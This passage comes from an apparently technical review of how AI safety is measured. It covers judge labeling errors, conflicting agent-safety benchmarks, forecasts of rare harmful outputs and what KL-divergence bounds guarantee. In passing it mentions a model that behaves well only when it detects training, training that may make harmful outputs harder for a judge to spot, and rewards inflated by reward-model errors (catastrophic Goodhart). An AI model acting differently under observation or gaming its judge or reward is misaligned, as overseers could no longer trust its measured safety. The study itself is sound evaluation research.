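Full should never be lower than Ans, since the answer is part of the response. Yet for VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, Full was 15.4% and Ans was 16.6%. In 41 of 1,600 responses, the judge labeled the answer unsafe but the whole response safe. At least one of the two labels must be wrong each time, so the judge made at least 41 labeling errors. Truncation may have contributed, because the judge received only the first 4,000 and last 2,000 characters of long texts.

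VibeThinker-3B also often failed to reach an answer. On one set of 1,200 requests, it had only 765 recorded answers, of which 140 were unsafe. That is 18.3% of the answers but 11.7% of the requests. Qwen2.5-3B, the model it came from, answered every request and had an unsafe rate of 15.5%, so VibeThinker-3B looks more dangerous when the rate is calculated over answers and less dangerous when it is calculated over requests. Latif and colleagues warn against treating missing answers as refusals. If all the missing answers had been unsafe, VibeThinker-3B's rate over all requests would be 47.9%.

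Even how a small open model ranked against large commercial ones depended on the judge. On requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged 5.7% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers unsafe, the highest rate of the four models, compared with 3.4% for GPT-5.5, 4.8% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. The benchmark's own judge, which decides whether a response fulfills the request, gave Qwen2.5-1.5B the lowest rate, 13.1%, against 17.0% to 23.2% for the others.

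### Benchmarks that rank the same models differently

A developer who wants to avoid these choices may pick the model with the best official score on a safety benchmark. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether one agent-safety benchmark can substitute for another. They ran four such benchmarks, with their official scoring, on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025.

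In one of the benchmarks, R-Judge, a model reads records of agents at work and labels each one safe or unsafe. Its headline score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527. Its F1 is

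2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690

Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower than this, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. The program would have scored only 0.5 if the measure had been the average of accuracy on safe records and accuracy on unsafe ones.

Three of the benchmarks produced results for the same 18 models. The table shows four of these models, with higher scores meaning safer.

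| Model | R-Judge: safe records recognized | InjecAgent: planted instructions resisted | AgentHarm: harmful tasks not completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama-3.1-8B was the safest of the 18 models on AgentHarm and the worst at recognizing safe records. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. This may have raised Llama-3.1-8B's score, because it is a fairly weak model. Weakness can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral-Nemo did even worse on a difficult science test and its AgentHarm safety score was only 0.35.

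The benchmarks can disagree and still be valid, since they test different behaviors. After adjusting for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a separate test of compliance with harmful requests, but only 0.13 between AgentHarm and avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. With 19 models, even the 0.72 is imprecise (95% interval 0.17 to 0.97), but the results support using AgentHarm as evidence about compliance more than as a measure of general safety.

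Small samples of models can also suggest relationships that aren't there. Across seven models, recognizing safe records and doing well on AgentHarm seemed to trade off, with a correlation of −0.64, but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of the random sets of seven drawn from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

### Judges that overlook changes in meaning

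Testers often trust a judge because its verdicts are stable and tend to match people's. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that a valid judge must also change its verdict when something important changes. They had seven judges assess whether scientific claims went further than the evidence, then edited the claims. Some edits changed only the form, such as word order. Others made the claim stronger or broader, for example by removing a "may" or extending a result from one river basin to all basins. Three people independently decided whether each edit made the claim go further.

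The judges kept their verdicts after 94.5% of the edits to form, but changed them after only 31.9% of the edits to meaning. Both numbers are necessary, because a judge that always gave the same verdict would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second. The judges changed their verdicts after 44.5% of the edits that made a claim cover more cases by strengthening a quantifier, and after 21.0% of the edits that made a claim more confident by removing a hedge.

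A judge's agreement with existing labels is only limited evidence that it assesses what people were asked to assess. Using only surface features of the text, Chen and colleagues reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public data sets, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers.

These judges were looking for exaggeration in science, so 31.9% is not an estimate of how often safety judges notice harm. But a small change can matter just as much in a safety test, where one added detail may turn a vague response into usable instructions. If one model's failures are mostly subtle and another's are blatant, a judge that tends to miss small changes would catch a smaller share of the first model's failures and make that model look safer than it is.

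### Correcting for judge error

When a tester knows how often the judge errs, the formula for the measured rate can be solved for the true one:

true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect diagnostic tests. In the example with measured rates of 60% and 46%, the corrected rates are (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 and (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60. Both equal 0.5, so the false difference disappears. To estimate the error rates, the tester has people label a sample of responses and compares their labels with the judge's.

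The tester has to correct for the judge's errors separately for each model. Averaged over the two models, the judge's TPR is 0.83 and its FPR is 0.23. With those averages, the corrected failure rates would be 62% and 38%, and the false gap would grow from 14 points to 23. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's performance for each model and, where relevant, each attack method, which studies rarely do.

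The correction makes the estimate less precise, because dividing by 0.60 makes the sampling error about 1.7 times as large and the estimated error rates are uncertain too. The problem is worst for rare failures. If people label 100 harmless responses from a model and the judge has wrongly flagged five of them, the margin of error on the judge's false-positive rate is about 4 percentage points either way, which is too wide to distinguish a true failure rate of 1% from one of 3%.

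Shang and colleagues had people check 84 labels of action safety, and a panel of five judges agreed with them on 78.6%. The labels came from four models, about 21 each, too few to correct each model's rate. But when the judges were unanimous, they matched the people 97.4% of the time, so having people decide the split cases could remove much of the error with modest extra effort.

The researchers also tested whether judges favored models from their own company, by replacing each such judge with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. No model's rate of safe actions changed by more than 2.0 points, so favoritism is unlikely to explain the 12.9-point gap between the closest frontier and open-weight groups. However, this check would not detect a bias that all the judges share.

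No formula can fix labels that measure the wrong thing. Chen and colleagues note that corrections of this kind inherit any flaws in the labels used to estimate the error rates. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) recommend rescaling a judge's scores when it merely uses the scale differently from people, but say rescaling won't help when it responds to a different quality. Missing responses call for upper and lower bounds on the failure rate. On InjecAgent, where one model produced usable output in only 38.7% of cases, Wang and colleagues calculated the results twice, counting every unusable output first as safe and then as a failure.

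A correction can also go out of date when the model changes. Latif and colleagues trained VibeThinker-3B with a method called ESPG, which rewarded responses that Claude Opus 4.8 graded as safe, and then used the same judge to measure the result. The unsafe rate as measured by Full fell from 15.4% to 9.9%. In principle, training could produce this drop by making harmful responses harder for the judge to recognize. If the judge had no false positives and its true-positive rate fell from 0.90 to 0.58, the measured rate would drop by about this much even if the true failure rate stayed at 17%.

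The failure rate also fell under SORRY-Bench's own judge, from 38.5% to 19.0%, which suggests that at least part of the improvement is real, although the two measurements may not have used the same settings. To find out how much of the improvement is real, people would have to label a new sample of the trained model's responses, because the judge's old error rates may no longer apply.

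## Can a score forecast a rare or sudden behavior?

A failure rate measures only the failures seen in testing, but developers also have to plan for failures that haven't happened yet. The next model may be able to do something dangerous that today's model can't, and a model that passed every test may still misbehave once in ten million conversations. Forecasting either kind of failure means extrapolating a score, which works only if the score starts to change before the behavior appears.

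### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. If dangerous abilities are like this, a developer might get no warning before training a model that has one.

A pass/fail score can make steady progress look like a sudden jump. Suppose a model must get all 20 tokens right to pass a task, and it gets each one right independently with probability p. It then passes with probability p²⁰ and makes 20(1 − p) errors on average.

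| Accuracy per token | Average number of errors | All 20 tokens right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 6 | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

As accuracy per token rises, the number of errors falls linearly, but the success rate barely changes at first and then rises steeply. Raising accuracy from 0.80 to 0.81 adds 0.3 percentage points to the success rate, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 15.

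In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used this arithmetic to explain many of the reported jumps. They gave multiplication and addition problems to four models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. On problems with four- or five-digit answers, the share of fully correct answers rose sharply with model size, but the improvement was smooth when they scored the same outputs by the number of tokens that needed changing. They also found that small models scored above zero even on the pass/fail measure, once the test had enough problems to detect rare successes. A model that succeeds 0.08% of the time will probably get nothing right on a 100-question test.

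In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scores. One requires the model's output to match the target text exactly, and the other requires the model to give the correct option the highest probability.

Schaeffer and colleagues did not rule out emergent abilities in language models, and Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists thought the work didn't fully dispel the idea. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), continuous scores smooth out some jumps but not all. For example, when training runs differ only in their random seed, some can gain an ability while others don't. The average over many runs may then rise gradually even though single runs don't. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

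If two mistakes make a set of dangerous instructions useless, the harm depends on the pass/fail score, and the jump in harm is real even if the underlying progress is smooth. A continuous score, such as the average number of errors, is useful as an early warning. A model that averages two errors on a dangerous task is much closer to success than one that averages six, although a small pass/fail test may give both a zero.

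### Why multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict

Even a continuous score can be hard to extrapolate. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) uses five model families and twelve benchmarks to examine how testers compute accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Testers start with the log probability of the right option among everything the model could write. They convert this to a probability, divide it by the total probability of the listed options, and mark the question correct if the right option has the largest share.

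At each step, the researchers measured how well each question's result tracked the computing power used in training. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, log probability had a correlation above 0.75 with computing power for about 90% of questions. After the division, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high, and marking the answers right or wrong, the last step, weakened the correlations further.

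Accuracy is hard to predict because it also depends on the wrong options. If the right one of four options has probability 0.4, the model answers correctly when the other three have 0.2 each, but incorrectly when one of them has 0.6. Accuracy therefore depends on the logit difference between the right option and its strongest competitor. The competitor's logit also changes as models grow, and these changes don't cancel out when averaged over questions. The Brier score, a continuous measure of squared error, had removed some jumps in the 2023 study, but it didn't restore predictability because it also depends on the wrong options.

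A developer who tracks dangerous knowledge with a multiple-choice test could forecast the probability the model assigns to the right answers more reliably than its accuracy. But that forecast wouldn't show when the model will start choosing those answers. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest also forecasting the probability of each wrong option, question by question, but they leave open whether anyone can do this accurately.

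### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

Rare behaviors are hard to forecast because testing covers far fewer conversations than deployment does. If a model passes all of n independent tests, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. A model that passes a thousand tests could therefore still fail 0.3% of the time, or 3,000 times in a million conversations.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more out of each test by measuring how close it came to failure. For every prompt x they compute an elicitation probability p(x), the chance that a response to x shows the behavior. The forecast then takes three steps:

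1. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p(x)).
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of prompts that score at least ψ.
3. Extend the line to S = 1/n to forecast the highest score among n prompts in deployment.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. It implies that log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose one test prompt in 100 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. Shrinking it by a third again gives −2.67, so the forecast for the worst of 10,000 prompts is 0.2%. Repeating the step gives 1.7% for the worst of 100,000 and 6.5% for the worst of a million. A tester who sampled one response to each of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly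 see no failures.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100, 500 or 1,000 of the prompts to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their base versions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a log-normal curve fitted to all the probabilities. If the 72% and the 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude.

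The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal curve. This is an advantage because an underestimate gives false reassurance. But the extrapolations covered at most about three orders of magnitude, and the test and deployment prompts came from the same source. That would no longer be true if people adapted their requests to the model.

### Estimating the chance of a rare output

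Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a narrower problem whose true answer they could measure. They fed random text from eight specified distributions to three small transformers that always output their most probable token. They then tested methods for estimating how often a model would output a particular token, with true rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured the true rates with about 4.3 billion samples, but allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model.

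One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from an altered distribution q that produces the rare output more often than the original distribution p. It then weights each occurrence of that output by p(x)/q(x), so if an input x is 1,000 times as likely under q, an occurrence on that input counts as a thousandth. The other approach, activation extrapolation, fits a distribution to the model's internal activations or logits and calculates the rare output's probability from the tail, without needing an example of that output.

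Importance sampling was more accurate, but it requires inputs that trigger the behavior. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate. They also worry about a model that behaves well only when it detects signs of training, and the inputs that make such a model misbehave might be just as hard to find.

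### Tests from 2026

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison on the same three transformers. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no triggering input and estimated the probability as exactly zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted all the estimates using the true probabilities, which removed the zeros, but a developer wouldn't have those probabilities. The best form of activation extrapolation tested avoided zeros but gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

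Parulekar and Liu also introduced a less biased method, and whether it won depended on how they scored the errors. For a true probability p and an estimate q, the loss in the 2024 study was

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. Activation extrapolation beat the new method under this loss because its estimates erred on the high side. The new method generally did better when errors in both directions counted about equally. A safety team that would rather investigate false alarms than miss a real danger could reasonably choose activation extrapolation, even though it is more biased.

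*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the forecasts of the worst prompt on real conversations, using user messages marked as toxic in the WildChat data set. The score was the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

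Forecasting a rare behavior by extending a trend in scores assumes that the scores will continue along a straight line and that the test includes the kind of prompt that causes the worst failures. Either assumption can be wrong. A better method is less likely to make up for missing prompts, because common prompts may carry little information about rare ones.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore trained models to make the forecast more accurate. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the forecast's squared error about 60-fold and also made the worst leak much less likely. The training included a safeguard that prevented it from improving the forecast by raising the risk. In a run without that safeguard, and with a fixed split between test and deployment prompts, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest leak probability rose from about 0.11 to over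 0.5.

### When the score follows only one wording

In many of their experiments, Jones and colleagues used the probability of one fixed sentence of harmful instructions, because they could compute it in a single pass through the model. The probability of the behavior is a sum over every response that would count:

P(behavior | x) = Σ P(y | x), over all responses y that show the behavior

A fixed wording is only one of the terms that add up to the behavior's probability, so its own probability is a lower limit, and often a very loose one. If a model is certain to give the instructions but each of the 15 tokens in a particular wording has a probability of 0.4, that wording has a probability of about one in a million.

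Scoring prompts by one fixed wording can also rank them in the wrong order. Suppose prompt A gets instructions half the time, but only one in a million of those responses uses the chosen sentence. Prompt B gets them 1% of the time, and one in a thousand of those responses uses it. The scores are 5 × 10⁻⁷ for A and 10⁻⁵ for B, so B looks 20 times as risky as A, although A is actually 50 times as risky as B. Since the forecast uses only the ten highest scores, it could be based entirely on the wrong prompts.

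Jones and colleagues checked this in a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled 100 to 500 responses to each of 10,000 prompts and counted every response that contained a keyword for the substance in question. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. This is encouraging, but so few samples can't measure probabilities much below 1%, so the experiment provides little evidence about very rare behavior. Counting keywords is also imperfect, since a warning may contain the keyword and usable instructions may omit it.

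The risk score in the password game would have missed many leaks because it covered only the first token of each reply. One of the untrained models leaked the password 388 times in 8,064 sampled replies, and 170 of those leaks (44%) came only after the first token. The trained version didn't leak the password in any of its sampled replies, which is evidence that training had not just moved the leaks to later in the text.

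In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use a judge to assess whole responses, so the estimate doesn't depend on a response's exact wording. They steer a copy of the model toward harmful answers, sample from the copy, and reweight the results to match the original model. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The estimate still applies to only one exact request, and even harmless rewording could change it by several orders of magnitude. The judge's false positives also matter more at such low rates. If one response in 10,000 is harmful and the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, about 91% of the flagged responses will be harmless.

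### What "not observed in testing" can support

A developer may argue that a model is safe to release because testers never observed a certain behavior. The strength of that argument depends on which prompts the testers used. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often models produce extremely long or repetitive responses, and their estimates varied substantially with how they generated the prompts. They advise reading such probabilities as controlled comparisons, not as estimates of how often the behavior will occur in use.

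In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took real users' conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next response, and counted the misbehavior. The Decoder reports that the method correctly predicted whether problems would become more or less common 92% of the time. According to the news site AlgeriaTech, the method can't reliably detect behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a behavior just below that limit would occur almost 5,000 times a day.

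If a behavior doesn't appear in such a test, that can justify releasing the model when the behavior is a nuisance, such as an occasional false statement about which tool the model used. It can't justify removing an output filter or a monitor that guards against a catastrophe, because a single failure could be too many. Williams and colleagues propose that developers publish expected rates before release and compare them with what users encounter. This would expose bad forecasts of common misbehavior within days, but for a behavior expected once in ten billion messages, developers could wait a long time to learn whether the forecast was right.

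## What does a small KL divergence guarantee about behavior?

When a behavior is too rare to observe, a developer can argue from a new model's similarity to an old one. If millions of people have used the old model without a catastrophe, and the new model stays close to it, the new model should be about as safe. Developers usually measure this similarity with KL divergence. The strength of the argument depends on how small the divergence is and which prompts the developer measured it on.

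### What the number adds up and averages over

KL(new, old) averages over the new model's responses and KL(old, new) over the old model's, so one can be small when the other is large. Suppose the old model adds a safety warning to 1% of its responses and the new model never does. KL(new, old) can then be as low as log(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats, while KL(old, new) is infinite. If the new model instead starts doing something in 1% of its responses that the old model never did, the two values are reversed. (Real models give every text some probability, so the infinite value would be large but finite.) The usual RLHF penalty is based on KL(new, old), so it can be small when the model loses a rare behavior but is large when the model gains one the old model almost never showed.

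Since token probabilities multiply, their logarithms add, and the KL divergence of a whole response is a sum over its tokens:

KL(π, π₀) = Σₜ E[ KL between the next-token distributions at position t ]

where the new model π writes the text before each position. Some developers report the total and others the average per token, and the two can give very different impressions. A value of 0.002 nats per token looks negligible, but over 1,000 tokens it comes to 2 nats.

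The KL divergence is also averaged over prompts. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is a dangerous request, and training raises the compliance rate on those requests from 1% to 99%. This change produces a divergence of 4.5 nats on each dangerous request but adds only 0.00045 nats to the average.

### Pinsker's bound

A small KL divergence does guarantee something about every behavior at once. Choose any behavior, and let p be the share of the new model's responses to a prompt that show it and q the share of the old model's. Sorting responses into two groups, those that show the behavior and those that don't, can only reduce the divergence, so

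KL(new, old) ≥ p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log( (1 − p)/(1 − q) )

The right-hand side is never less than 2(p − q)². To see why, subtract 2(p − q)² from it and differentiate with respect to q, which gives

(q − p) · [ 1/(q(1 − q)) − 4 ]

Since q(1 − q) is at most 1/4, the bracket is never negative. The difference therefore falls until q reaches p, where it is zero, and rises afterwards. Rearranging gives Pinsker's inequality:

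|p − q| ≤ √( KL / 2 )

The same bound holds for the average over prompts, because the average of a square root is never more than the square root of the average. It also holds for KL(old, new), since swapping p and q leaves |p − q| unchanged.

In the toy case, KL(after, before) was 1.56 nats, so no behavior's rate could have changed by more than 88 percentage points. Deflection rose by 76 points. At 2 nats the bound reaches 100 points, so it no longer rules out any change.

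### A hundredfold rise in a rare behavior

Suppose a model complies with 0.01% of dangerous requests, and after training it complies with 1%. If the training scales up all the harmful responses by the same factor and scales down all the others by another, the cost is

0.01 · log(0.01/0.0001) + 0.99 · log(0.99/0.9999) = 0.036 nats

For a KL divergence of 0.036 nats, Pinsker's bound allows the probability of a behavior to change by up to 13 percentage points, so a rise in the rate of harmful answers from 0.01% to 1% is well within it. Yet over a million dangerous requests, that rise would increase the number of harmful answers from 100 to 10,000.

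Pinsker's bound is loose here because it is the same whether a behavior starts at 0.01% or at 50%. A developer who knows the starting rate can solve the earlier inequality for the exact maximum of p. The table shows this maximum for a behavior that starts at 0.01%.

| KL(new, old) per response | Highest possible new rate | Change allowed by Pinsker's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 nats | 0.08% | 2.2 points |
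| 0.01 nats | 0.38% | 7.1 points |
| 0.1 nats | 2.3% | 22 points |
| 1 nat | 16% | 71 points |
| 2 nats | 28% | 100 points |

Even the exact limits allow increases that would matter a great deal. A large change in what a model usually does produces a large KL divergence, but a rare response can become many times more common while adding little, because its change is weighted by its new probability, which is still small. These are worst cases, and most training that produces a KL divergence of 0.1 nats will mainly change something other than harmful answers, but the KL value alone can't show whether it did.

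### A bound on the wrong prompts

The guarantee covers only the prompts and surrounding instructions on which the divergence was measured. An appendix by Latif and colleagues gives an example. In their comparison of training methods, they trained VibeThinker-3B with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same prompt. During training, a system prompt told the model to refuse harmful requests, and the KL penalty was applied with that prompt in place. They then tested the model in plain chat, without the system prompt.

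They derive the same Pinsker bound and point out that it doesn't carry over from prompts with the safety instruction to plain chat. A model could stay very close to its starting point with the instruction and still change a lot without it. To limit the unsafe rate in plain chat, a developer would have to bound the divergence in plain chat.

In this case the unsafe rate in plain chat barely changed, from 15.4% to 15.2%, so the gap in the guarantee did no visible harm there. But accuracy on 200 math problems fell from 93% to 88%, mostly because the model more often failed to give a final answer. The drop is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.052).

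The training log would have been weak reassurance even under the safety instruction. The logged estimate stayed below about 0.0019 nats per token, and responses averaged 750 to 790 tokens. If the estimate is taken at face value, the divergence could be up to about 1.5 nats per response, and Pinsker's bound then allows the probability of a behavior to change by up to 87 percentage points. The estimate is also biased, because the trainer sampled text with altered probabilities and computed the divergence with the unaltered ones.

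Latif and colleagues' own method, ESPG, penalizes the distance between the new and old weights instead. That penalty doesn't depend on any prompts. But to turn it into a limit on the unsafe rate, they would need to know how sharply that rate can change with the weights, which they did not estimate.

The same problem arises in ordinary fine-tuning, where a developer adapts a finished model to a new task. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, define a model's alignment on a skill, such as refusing dangerous requests, as the average log probability it gives to ideal responses. They assume that the original model already produces exactly the ideal distribution of responses. The loss of alignment is then

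E[ log π_original(y|x) − log π_tuned(y|x) ] = E[ KL(π_original, π_tuned) ]

with both averages taken over the alignment prompts. A developer who fine-tunes a model on math problems and checks the divergence on math problems has therefore measured a different quantity.

No real model refuses perfectly, but the practical advice doesn't depend on that assumption. A developer can send dangerous requests to both models and compute the divergence on those requests. Pinsker's inequality then limits the change in failure rate on that kind of request.

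The timing of a measurement also matters, because a check early in fine-tuning could look deceptively good. According to Springer and colleagues, the first steps of fine-tuning may avoid the directions in weight space on which safety depends, but the curvature of the training objective bends the path toward them. Under their conditions, the distance moved in those directions grows with the square of training time, and the loss of alignment grows with the square of that distance. Early on, the loss therefore grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. At exactly that rate, doubling the training time would multiply the loss by 16.

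Their experiments tested other parts of the theory. They fine-tuned two small models on seven data sets, including one of 100 ordinary math problems, and had a judge rate the models' responses to 520 harmful requests. Every data set made the models more harmful. When all of a model's weights were trained, a measure of how far the update moved in the safety-sensitive directions separated most of the risky data sets from the benign ones. The measure didn't work well for LoRA, a common method that trains only a small set of added weights.

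### A few decisive tokens

Even on the right prompts, the total divergence doesn't show where in a response the models differ. In *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen Pilot Team (2026) compared Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B with two versions that reinforcement learning had made better at math. At every token, they measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that never exceeds log 2. It was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for the version trained with a method called DAPO, and at more than 98% for the one trained with SimpleRL. On average, it was highest near the start of a response and rose slightly again at the end.

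The few positions that changed accounted for the improvement. The researchers let the SimpleRL model write solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, but took the next token from the original model wherever the two diverged strongly. Replacing about 5% of the tokens, or 29 per response, reduced accuracy from 25.5% to the original model's 8%. The DAPO model had improved more, and erasing its gain took 173 replacements per response. Most of the replacement tokens looked reasonable to a human reader.

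At positions with high divergence, the trained model's top-ranked token was usually among the original model's top three. Promoting such a token increases KL divergence much less than introducing one the original model would almost never have produced. These results concern mathematics rather than safety, but they show that two models can agree at almost every position and still perform very differently.

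Refusals may depend on even fewer tokens. In 2025, Qi and colleagues reported that safety alignment can be concentrated in the opening tokens of a response, which Latif and colleagues cite as a known weakness. Suppose a model begins its response to a dangerous request with a refusal 99% of the time and with "Sure" 1% of the time, and the first word determines whether it refuses or complies. Raising the chance of "Sure" to 50% produces a KL divergence of 1.6 nats from the original model, all at the first token, or 0.003 nats per token over a 500-token response. A change in writing style could produce the same 0.003 nats at each token without changing any refusals.

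Developers can penalize divergence more heavily where it matters. One earlier method, Deep Token, places extra KL penalties on the first five tokens. This protects the start of a response but does not address cases where the model begins with a refusal and then complies.

### When a reward model's errors escape the penalty

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied when the KL penalty in RLHF can limit the damage from errors in the reward model. They write the reward that developers can compute as

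U = V + X

where V is the response's true utility and X is the reward model's error. The answer depends on how quickly large errors become rare among the reference model's responses. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. Otherwise it is light-tailed, as with a normal distribution.

Their first theorem says that if the reward is heavy-tailed, some model has an average reward as high as you like and a KL divergence as close to zero as you like. To construct one, make responses with rewards above t occur with probability c/t. The average reward then rises by at least about c, and the cost is approximately

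(c/t) · log( (c/t) / P(U > t) )

Suppose the original model's chance of a reward above t is 1/t³. If the new model gets rewards above 1,000 in 1% of its responses, its KL divergence from the original is 0.15 nats. If it instead gets rewards above 100,000 in 0.01% of its responses, the average gain is at least as large, but the divergence is only 0.0024 nats. With a light tail such as e⁻ᵗ, the divergence would be about 10 nats in both cases, so making the high rewards rarer and more extreme would not reduce it.

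If true utility is light-tailed, its average can move only slightly when the divergence is small. The model can therefore receive an enormous reward and be no more useful than before, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart.

The KL penalty works much better when the reward model's errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if error and utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, the best model's expected utility grows without limit as the penalty weakens. Some of the optimization is wasted on the reward model's errors, but the rest still increases utility.

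Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate it. They give an example in which utility follows a standard normal distribution. The reward model scores very good and very bad responses exactly right, but its scores for middling ones have random errors with a variance of 4. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet as you select for higher rewards, the average utility of the selected responses approaches the average for all responses, because nearly all the top scores go to middling responses with large positive errors. Such dependence could also explain why other researchers have seen real quality fall under strong optimization.

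To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The rewards looked approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed, though one plot of Starling's scores for random tokens was ambiguous.

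They also searched for token sequences that Starling scored unusually highly. The highest-scoring one was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence, and it would raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

This is encouraging evidence about two small reward models, although a light-tailed reward only suggests that the error is light-tailed too. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts and might have missed a few with extreme scores. The theorem also shows only that bad low-KL models exist, and Kwa and colleagues don't expect training to usually find them. Developers can rule out the extreme case by capping the reward. But if the true stakes are heavy-tailed, as in stock trading, a cap removes the incentive to avoid very large losses.

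### Chi-squared divergence as a replacement

The cheap route to rare responses exists because KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue for the chi-squared divergence, which uses the ratio itself:

χ²(π, π₀) = ½ · E₀[ ( π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) − 1 )² ]

where E₀ is the average over the reference model's responses. Raising a behavior from 0.01% to 1% costs 0.49 on this scale, compared with 0.036 nats of KL. If the behavior starts at one in a million instead, the KL cost of reaching 1% only about doubles, to 0.082 nats, but the chi-squared cost rises a hundredfold, to 50.

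A limit on chi-squared divergence therefore gives a guarantee that gets stricter for rarer behaviors. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

|p − q| ≤ √( 2 · χ² · q(1 − q) )

Under a chi-squared limit of 0.036, a behavior that starts at 0.01% can reach at most 0.28%. By the same argument, average reward can rise by at most √(2 · χ² · variance of the reward). When the variance is finite, as it is for the 1/t³ tail above, a small chi-squared divergence rules out the enormous rewards that a small KL divergence allows.

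Huang and colleagues prove a similar result for the models that maximize reward minus a penalty for diverging from the original model. Let R be the range of the reward and β the weight of the penalty. Under a KL penalty, the optimal model can make a response up to about exp(R/β) times as likely as it was before training. If the penalty adds chi-squared divergence to KL, the factor is at most about 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, the limit is about 485 million for KL alone and 21 for the combined penalty.

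They also prove that chi-squared divergence limits how much less accurate a reward model can be on the new model's responses than on the reference model's. A penalty on this divergence therefore grows as the reward model becomes less reliable.

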